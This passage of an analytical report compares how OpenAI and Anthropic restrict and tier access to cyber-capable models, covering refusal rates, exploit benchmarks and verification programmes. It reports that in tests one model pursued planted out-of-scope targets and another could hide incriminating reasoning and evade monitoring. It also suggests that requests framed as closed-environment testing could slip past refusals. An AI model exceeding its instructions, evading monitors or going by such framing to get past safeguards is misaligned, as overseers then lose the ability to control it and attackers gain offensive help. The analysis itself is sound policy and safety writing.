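| GPT-5.6 Sol, default restrictions | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test mainly measures willingness. GPT-5.6-Cyber's score of 95.0% means that it rarely refuses such requests, not that 95.0% of its attacks succeed against real systems.

Blue raises Sol's score by only half a percentage point because the main obstacle to advanced requests is Sol's own refusals. According to OpenAI, Blue removes the classifiers' blocks on cybersecurity work, but Sol's training still leads it to decline highly dual-use requests, such as attacking a live production system to test it. OpenAI had to train a different model to get past these refusals.

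The pattern is the opposite for less extreme tasks. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Blue raised Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on proof-of-concept exploits and from 8% to 66% on red-teaming tasks. Sol itself mostly did not refuse these tasks, and the classifiers had been blocking them. An approved defender in Blue can therefore confirm that a flaw is real, which is what most defenders need, but still cannot get much help with a complete attack.

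"Removes" may overstate what Blue does, because monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous requests stay in place.

OpenAI published sample answers to show what Red adds. In one, the user requests a Mac program that gets around the prompts protecting the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief who has them may not need the password. Sol refuses under both the default restrictions and Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answers. A red team might want such a tool to find out what an intruder could take from a company laptop. But in May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things that remained blocked for verified users of its general model, and a thief could use this tool just as well, so in Red OpenAI depends heavily on having chosen the right people.

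GPT-5.6-Cyber was also better than Sol at some tasks, but not all. It did better on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working exploits. It did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to the model's shorter, less detailed reports. On the harder ExploitBench, Sol did better under the standard limits and used fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes.

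OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. One flaw was in the part of V8 that speeds up code by translating it for the processor. That part skipped a safety check, so an undefined value could turn into an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 might not check whether the position existed, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory outside the list. GPT-5.6-Cyber found a second flaw that let the attack escape V8's inner protective barrier. OpenAI reported both flaws, and Google issued a fix. OpenAI also counted more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an ordinary user extra privileges.

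OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, below Critical, because it improved on Sol only in the specialised tasks it was trained for, and not by enough to reach Critical. The definition of Critical also depends on how much a model does without human help. In OpenAI's account of the V8 work, researchers used the model and validated its findings, so the number of flaws found does not show how much of the work the model could have done alone.

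### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI was testing Astra while it prepared Daybreak's new tiers. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the designation on 1 September.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to being able to run any command the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts per flaw and earns full marks if any of them reaches the last stage. Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

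OpenAI suspected that Astra's score was inflated because the model had learned about some of these flaws from its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that to take control. This skill would be useful to an attacker, but it differs from working out an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. An appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September gives Astra 31.5%. Both Astra scores are far below 100%, but contamination need not explain the whole drop. ExploitBench takes the best of five attempts and gives partial credit, whereas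 OpenAI discusses the newer test by how often the model managed to run code. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

Two further tests suggest that memory does not explain Astra's lead. In SRE-Bench, models must work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 programs that its makers wrote privately. Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt, and Sol 55.9%. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges on software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, which the models could not have read about. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one.

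By this time OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag exercises behind its December warning because models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative.

The definition of Critical refers to real, hardened systems, so the expert-led assessments of a browser and an operating system matter most. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools. The model could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research, whereas in ordinary AI-assisted research a person points the model towards promising code and away from dead ends.

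Astra built a chain of exploits that took effect when the browser opened a web page file. The chain escaped the sandbox, the sealed area where a browser runs untrusted code, and ran commands on the computer itself. Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

Some outside evidence addresses the other criterion for Critical, which concerns whole attacks on hardened targets. Irregular, which had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, also ran Astra through ten long scenarios. Astra completed nine at least once, against six for Sol, although its average success rate was 59%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes later results from the UK AI Security Institute's most demanding cyber range, a practice network built to find out whether AI can mount novel attacks on a hardened company. GPT-6 Astra completed 11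 tests before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and Sol failed all 12. A practice network may lack a real company's human defenders, but these results make OpenAI's cautious September rating look well founded.

### The delay and the staged release

OpenAI delayed Astra for two overlapping reasons. After the Hugging Face breach in July, which involved a different model, it paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

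The second reason was the finding of 6 August. OpenAI tightened network controls, encrypted the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI stopped only part of the work and continued what already complied. The Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Whether the partial stop satisfies that requirement depends on whether the August controls count as those safeguards. The framework's text does not settle this, and OpenAI had not yet designated the model Critical when it imposed the controls.

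OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme would get it first, and that developers and subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans would follow within days. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was beginning with "full production cyber safeguards", so early access did not in itself mean looser limits. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes users' frustration at the staggered rollout, for which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

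OpenAI gave a smaller group of testers full use of Astra's cyber skills. A spokesperson told Fortune that the group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. The company planned to open advanced work to Daybreak Blue once it was confident it had calibrated the model well. At launch, the company expected to loosen the safeguards for defenders "in the coming weeks".

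Other users could ask Astra to review code for security problems and write patches, but not to write a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI's completion tests showed only a small increase in strictness from Sol to Astra. Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept requests under its default restrictions, compared with 5% for Sol, and the two scored nearly the same on red-teaming. Under Blue, Astra was a little more helpful than Sol.

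OpenAI did most of its tightening elsewhere. It trained Astra to better resist jailbreaks, gave its monitoring more context from a risky user's other conversations, and made approved defenders wait. It also set stricter terms for Blue. Individuals who did not turn on Advanced Account Security would get only standard access, and OpenAI said it was taking further steps to restrict high-risk entities and places.

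*Path to Astra* reports benchmark results for Astra with Blue access. Defenders with that access therefore get a model that can exploit nearly any known V8 flaw but refuses or does not fully complete 96.5% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's completion test. The two results are compatible if Astra under Blue accepts exploit work that looks like testing in a closed environment and declines most requests that go further. A capable attacker with Blue access would then have good reason to phrase requests as that kind of testing.

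### After Astra

On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper than Astra. It rated both as High and below Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. GPT-6 Sol broke one of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets, as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Eligible Blue users could use both models with fewer refusals. The release shows that OpenAI sets restrictions model by model, so a less capable model does not inherit a Critical model's restrictions just because it comes later or shares a name.

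GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and OpenAI offers it through Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), on the technology site SiliconANGLE, calls it an Astra model. If so, OpenAI now supplies approved defenders with a specialised version of its first Critical model. The emphasis on scope is new. OpenAI had presented its earlier specialised models mainly as more permissive or more skilled, and after the Hugging Face breach it had more reason to worry about a model that goes beyond its instructions.

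The programme's budget also grew, from $10 million in credits in February to the $1 billion OpenAI was offering defenders on its *Daybreak* page by the autumn.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents them as general models for professional work, available in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and to developers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter cyber safeguards and acknowledged that they might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. This stronger version of Astra came with more limits, although OpenAI had promised in September to loosen them for defenders. That promise concerned Daybreak users, so the two policies can coexist, but defenders outside the programme did not get easier terms.

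### What OpenAI expected in April

In its April announcement, OpenAI judged that its existing class of safeguards was good enough for the broad release of its current models. It expected "versions of these safeguards to be sufficient for upcoming more powerful models", but thought that models it deliberately made more permissive would need tighter control. Less than four months later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

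The expectation proved fairly accurate for misuse by customers. OpenAI protects Astra against malicious users with refusals learned in training, classifiers and action against accounts. It was already using these kinds of safeguard in April and has since improved each of them. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. For Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals.

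Astra also needed safeguards that the April announcement did not describe. The framework requires protection while a Critical model is being developed, so OpenAI had to secure Astra inside the company before selling it. It required the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also extended to customers a system that monitors an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the agent if it appears to be exceeding its instructions.

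OpenAI's own tests showed the need for this second kind of protection. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

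The new monitoring runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and OpenAI does not apply it to Astra in one of its older developer interfaces. The monitoring also depends partly on the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests where OpenAI told it to.

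In April, OpenAI had also said it expected to tightly control models that it had deliberately made permissive. Astra was a general model with strict refusals, but OpenAI still withheld the model's advanced cyber skills from defenders it had already approved. OpenAI had anticipated something like this in the April announcement, where it wrote that future models would need "more expansive defenses" in "the long term". That need arose with its next major general model after GPT-5.6.

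## How do Anthropic and other developers handle the same problem?

OpenAI sold its general models to the public under default restrictions from the start, then widened access for defenders. By contrast, in April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model that it considered too dangerous for the general public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), and it gave that model only to organisations it had chosen. Over the next seven months, Anthropic moved to an arrangement much like OpenAI's. The two companies still differ in how they handle requests the public model may not answer and in how they produce the version for defenders.

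### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the programme launched on 7 April. The first 50 or so participants also included Google and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The partners used the model to search their own code for flaws.

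Anthropic limited the release for two reasons. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before similar models reached attackers. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and it hoped to offer Mythos-level skills to all its users only after it had them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model, but it reaches few of the people who need one. Anthropic expected that hundreds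 of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that safeguards for a general release had to be "both strong and precise enough", and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards that robust. One week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to everyone and said its safeguards were robust enough.

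The release was no surprise, since Anthropic had reported "swift progress" on safeguards on 28 May and promised a wide release within weeks, as Bloomberg Law noted. The two June statements are still hard to reconcile without considering what Anthropic gave up. The new safeguards were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic chose to block a good deal of legitimate security work rather than withhold the model's other capabilities from the public.

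### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both use the same underlying model and have the same price, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to Glasswing partners.

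When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* reports an example that Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, gave Reuters, in which a college student asks for help finding vulnerabilities in some code. Fable 5 would refuse, and Opus 4.8 would respond.

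Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the mechanism in more detail:

- The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.
- After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus. The user can return to Fable, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another switch.
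- Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.
- Developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a flagged request simply stops.

Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, so it may block the request. A user with a legitimate defensive purpose could then apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at that time relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but not on Mythos.

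The argument for this design is that Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so releasing Fable 5 gives attackers nothing new if every dangerous cyber request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports this claim for ordinary use. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the classifiers caught the requests and passed them on, while Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development. In a separate test with the fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks. However, nobody in that test tried to get past the classifiers, as an attacker would.

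### How many sessions the safeguards affect

At launch Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every blocked topic, so the share for cybersecurity alone is smaller. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never do security work. The share is almost certainly much higher for those who do, and Anthropic warns them on its help page to expect "high fallback rates" even though Fable can assist with routine security tasks. Because the figure counts sessions, it also doesn't show how much work moves to Opus, which can be most of a long session if the switch happens early.

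The figure also applies only to the first version of the safeguards. A US government order took both models offline on 12 June, and when Fable 5 returned on 1 July it had a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has kept adjusting the safeguards since.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its classifiers still flagged harmless requests by mistake more often in cybersecurity than in some other areas. By September the company charged customers for some requests that it blocked before the model had written anything, but only in biology, distillation and a narrow area of AI development. It chose those categories because its false positive rates were lowest there.

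Anthropic later gave its cheaper Opus line similar treatment. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) describes a late September session with Claude Opus 5.5 in which the safeguards stopped an answer, labelled the session as cyber-related and passed it to Opus 4.8. According to the notice he saw, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and these could sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

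Opus 4.8, a model from May, had become the fallback for flagged cyber requests across Anthropic's whole range. Fable sent flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Members of the public who asked for sensitive cyber help therefore got Opus 4.8's capabilities, even if they paid for a newer model.

### Giving out results instead of the model

In August Anthropic added a way for defenders to benefit from Mythos without using it directly. The company reasoned that most of the danger arises when a user can instruct the model and steer it towards harm. A user who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, has much less opportunity to do so.

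Anthropic first applied this to Claude Security, which scans customers' code. From 21 August the scans ran on Mythos 5. The customer selects code and gets a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit for any of the flaws. Anthropic also began working with security companies to run Mythos in the background of their products.

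This suits small hospitals and water utilities that lack the staff to run an advanced model, since they would get its findings through tools they already have. Some dual-use risk remains, because a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's code is valuable to an attacker. Anthropic says the scans are for code the customer owns, so the arrangement's safety depends partly on how well the company can enforce that.

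### Three tiers for verified users

By the autumn Anthropic had two programmes. Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for security teams that applied. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two under the name Cyber Verification Program. Verified users at every level now get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and their level determines what the models will do. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's help page for applicants, describes the levels and their limits.

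| Tier | Work it permits | Approved users per organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real and serious | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

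Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members move into that tier.

Every access level prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose. Most of these are harmful results rather than techniques, so the upper tiers can still allow attack techniques. For example, a Specialized team can attack a power grid's control software with the owner's permission, but it must not cause a blackout. By contrast, OpenAI's May list for its general model ruled out a technique, credential theft.

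The ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose puts little burden on defenders, since hardly anyone has reason to pretend to be an attacker. It may look weak because few criminals announce their intentions.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals on permitted work while it refines the safeguards. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service. The rules for these services follow the same reasoning as the August changes. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and hand over only reviewed results. It also accepts some defensive products that hide the model from the customer, but does not yet accept products that let customers instruct it.

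### What people without verification can do

The merger left strict limits on everyone else. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the company's generally available models as having conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". When it merged the programmes, Anthropic listed the work that remained available, which was mostly maintaining and securing one's own software: reviewing code, modelling threats, patching known problems, sorting security alerts and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. Analysing malware or checking whether an exploit works could trigger the classifiers, according to the October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

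Finding vulnerabilities in one's own code is almost exactly OpenAI's example of an ambiguous request. In June, Anthropic counted vulnerability finding among the ambiguous tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so its presence on the October list suggests that Anthropic has loosened this restriction somewhat. A later version of the help page mentions only reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting alerts. Anthropic may only have shortened the list, but an engineer reading it cannot be sure whether the classifiers will block a search for unknown flaws in her own program.

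### Why the old division stopped making sense

Anthropic's earlier programmes treated Mythos as the dangerous family and Opus as a safer one. That distinction no longer held by October, when Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its "most capable cyber model yet", although Mythos 5.1 was in the same programme.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives test results from November for CyScenarioBench, which measures cyber skill, and for a test in which models have to rediscover known flaws. Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% and 81.3%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and 78.3%. A programme that vetted Mythos users most carefully while giving Opus to a wider group would have put the stricter checks on the weaker model. Sorting users by the work they do, and giving each tier the same models, avoids that mistake and means Anthropic does not have to change its programmes whenever one family overtakes another.

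### The position in November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and kept the June arrangement. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Both cost a fifth less than the June models. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on the rediscovery test, ahead of Opus 5.5 on both.

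Fable's safeguards have little effect on users outside the restricted subjects, though a chemist or a security researcher would notice them much more. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

Every tier of Anthropic's verification programme now includes Mythos 5.2. In April, about 50 chosen organisations had access to a Mythos model. By November, an independent researcher with a paid subscription could apply for a stronger one, though only for defensive work. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, except for eligible customers who already had an agreement that it would keep no data.

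### Where the designs differ

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for about nine weeks before it released a restricted model of the same class. During that time, ordinary customers could not use a jailbreak to get Mythos-level help because they had no access to a Mythos model, but defenders outside Glasswing had no access either. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders sooner but relies on its safeguards from the first day. The two approaches have been more alike since September, when OpenAI made most of its verified defenders wait for Astra's advanced cyber skills.

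OpenAI's public models usually decline a request for an exploit and offer safer help or direct the user to the verification programme, while Anthropic's apps pass the request to Opus 4.8. If a harmless request triggers the classifier, an answer from an older model is better than none, so Anthropic can set its classifiers more strictly with less disruption to the public. The earlier worked example counted every wrongful block as a complete loss, but with a fallback some of those users still get a weaker answer. Attackers get the older model's help too, which is acceptable only as long as it adds little to what they could find elsewhere. Both companies use both approaches to some extent. OpenAI was already passing some suspicious requests to a less capable model in December 2025, and Anthropic's API refuses by default.

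Anthropic gives public and vetted users the same model and mainly varies the classifiers around it. OpenAI trains separate cyber models because lifting the classifiers did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol itself from refusing requests.

Using one model gives defenders the new capability on the day of release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together, as did their successors in November, whereas GPT-6 Cyber followed Astra by two months. But the shared design makes Fable depend heavily on its classifiers. Refusals trained into the shared model would also hinder Mythos's vetted users, which limits how far Anthropic can rely on them to protect Fable. Anthropic does train the model to decline dangerous requests, and it looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, but someone who defeats the classifiers is using the same model as vetted defenders.

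A separate model would offer more protection if the general one were much less skilled. This was only partly true of Sol, and OpenAI rated Astra, a general model, as Critical before GPT-6 Cyber existed. The remaining advantage of separate training is specialised skill, which is hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, well below Mythos 5.2, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show which model is better.

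### Where Anthropic and OpenAI have converged

In June, when Anthropic's wider programme was still only a plan, Axios described the leading developers as converging on selective access. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had closely similar systems. Both sell a general model with strict cyber limits and let individuals and organisations apply for a defensive level, called Defense Access at Anthropic and Daybreak Blue at OpenAI. Both reserve more aggressive work for a smaller group under tighter security rules, and both keep monitoring people after approving them.

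OpenAI's and Anthropic's access levels do not match exactly. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue allows most requests for proof-of-concept exploits. Anthropic's Defense Access covers checking that a flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. A lone researcher who needs a working demonstration may therefore find OpenAI's programme more useful, depending on how Anthropic's classifiers separate checking a flaw from exploiting it. Anthropic also has a third tier for tests on critical infrastructure, and involves the US government in every decision about it.

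### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google and Microsoft take part in trusted access, though Anthropic's documents describe only their role in access to Anthropic's models. Both were early Glasswing partners and sell Claude through their cloud services, but Anthropic decides which customers to trust. A customer who uses Claude through one of these services applies to Anthropic for verification, proves control of the cloud account and then turns on the approved tier. On one of Google's services, the customer must also agree to share data with Anthropic.

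That division of labour can limit access. Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic requires by default, so in October Anthropic offered the programme there only to customers with an exemption from its data retention rules.

After the June shutdown, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also joined Anthropic in drafting a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks and decide how developers should respond. This suggests they want restrictions to withstand jailbreaks, but a company could want that without offering verified users extra access.

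None of this establishes whether Google or Microsoft gives vetted defenders a less restricted version of its own most cyber-capable model. There is even less evidence about Meta and xAI, because *Redeploying Fable 5* does not name them among the companies working on the jailbreak ratings. Any of the four may still have such an arrangement, since Anthropic's documents support no conclusion either way. On this evidence, the convergence that Axios described involves only two companies.

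## Who gains access, and who is left out?

Until 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public programme that exempted defenders from its cyber rules. A bank, a student and a criminal with a paid account got much the same answers from the same models. Both companies now decide which users may do which cyber tasks, and some groups have benefited far more than others.

| Group | What became harder | What became available |
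|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developers | Writing or testing an exploit, even for a flaw in their own product | Stronger code review and patching |
| Independent researchers | The same, until they pass an identity check | The defensive level at each company |
| Security firms | Selling products built on the less restricted models | Every level, plus partnerships |
| Operators of essential services | The same as for developers, until approved | Early places for some large operators, subsidies and suppliers for the rest |
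| Public bodies | The same as for developers, until approved | Credits and training for US state and local governments, early models for some official testers |
| Organisations outside the United States and its allies | The same, with an extra ground for refusal | Little directly, though they can install patches that verified users help to write |

Under the default restrictions, OpenAI's latest general models rarely complete a request for a proof-of-concept exploit, so a developer who wants to attack her own product to see whether a newly announced flaw affects it now usually needs approval first. Ordinary developers may not notice this loss because the models have improved so much.

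### What applicants have to show

OpenAI asks individuals for a photo of an identity document. Companies request access through their OpenAI representative, which is easier for firms that already have one. OpenAI adds account-security rules, legal statements and monitoring as the models become more permissive.

Anthropic has published its requirements in much more detail. It accepts only paying customers. An individual needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its account administrators applies for everyone. The other requirements depend on the tier.

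| Tier | Security controls the organisation must attest to | Further evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly | A description of the security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant login, weekly keys, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Certificates, accreditation, credited discoveries or past test reports | Two weeks, currently longer |
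| Specialized Access | All of the above, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | None |

An attestation is the organisation's own formal statement that it has these controls, so a dishonest applicant may be able to claim them without the expense that an honest one has to bear.

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access, usually with a physical security key or something similar that a fake website can't trick a user into giving away. It will stop accepting long-lived access keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves. Large companies may already meet these requirements, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may not.

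Individuals can get only Defense Access "at this time", Anthropic said in October. The company gave no reason, but several Red Team controls, such as background checks and company-owned devices, depend on the applicant having an employer. The limit affects bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' systems for rewards. Cost is a smaller barrier. On Pro, one of the plans open to individuals, Mythos models are available only with extra usage credits, which users must buy.

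LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade press, describes the programme as a bargain in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. The main drawback for them is Anthropic's data retention rule. In September, Anthropic excluded organisations with zero data retention from the programme, according to van de Meer. Since October, an organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can join and keep it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality but has no exemption must either renegotiate that promise or stay out.

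### Grounds for refusal

In October Anthropic gave five factors that might lead it to turn an organisation down:

- The organisation's main business is something other than defence.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- The laws where it operates, or other local conditions, create a risk that someone will divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over access.
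- It mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, which in Anthropic's view makes it more likely that the capability will be passed on or repurposed.
- It has applied for a tier with higher requirements.

Applicants can address some of these factors, for example by supplying better proof of identity or applying for a lower tier. But a hospital software company cannot change its country's laws, however good its security is. Anthropic named no countries. Read literally, this factor could cover many governments, including democratic ones, that can order companies to cooperate with them. In practice, its scope depends on which governments Anthropic worries about.

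Having military or police customers is a reason for caution but does not rule an applicant out. Anthropic accepts applications from red teams inside governments, so it seems to be concerned mainly with contractors that might pass on what they learn. OpenAI appears more welcoming. In September it counted defence and law enforcement organisations among the 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces using Daybreak (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026)). A contractor that Anthropic turns down because of its customers might therefore get access to a comparable model from OpenAI.

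By early December, Anthropic had rewritten its help page without the list of factors. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, and keeps any lower tier that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Some organisations outside the United States can get access. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing covered more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. In April, OpenAI planned to extend its programme "over time" to "trusted democratic allies and partners". Neither company has described a comparable plan for defenders in other countries. Hospitals and power stations in those countries often run the same software as American ones, so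 they benefit when a verified user finds a flaw and the software's maker issues a patch. They don't get this benefit for software that only they use.

### Are the criteria objective?

In April, OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria, but its levels of access also depend on judgements about defensive effect. Its choice of whom to serve first also tests that promise.

OpenAI's action plan was to give priority to major security platforms and the largest cloud providers, and to start with the financial sector among key industries. Two days after its promise about objective criteria, OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up. All 17 have their headquarters in the United States, and eight are banks or other financial firms. There is a good argument for these priorities, since one improvement at a large security vendor can protect all its customers. But OpenAI is still choosing whom to serve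 first, and a small vendor can meet every identity and security requirement without becoming a priority.

Anthropic's earlier process was openly individual. BreachLock, a security-testing company that Anthropic approved, described the company as adjusting restrictions case by case, for one organisation and the particular use it had described. The October tiers replaced much of this with standard levels and published evidence requirements. A testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with any one of four things:

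- authority to assign numbers in the public catalogue of flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
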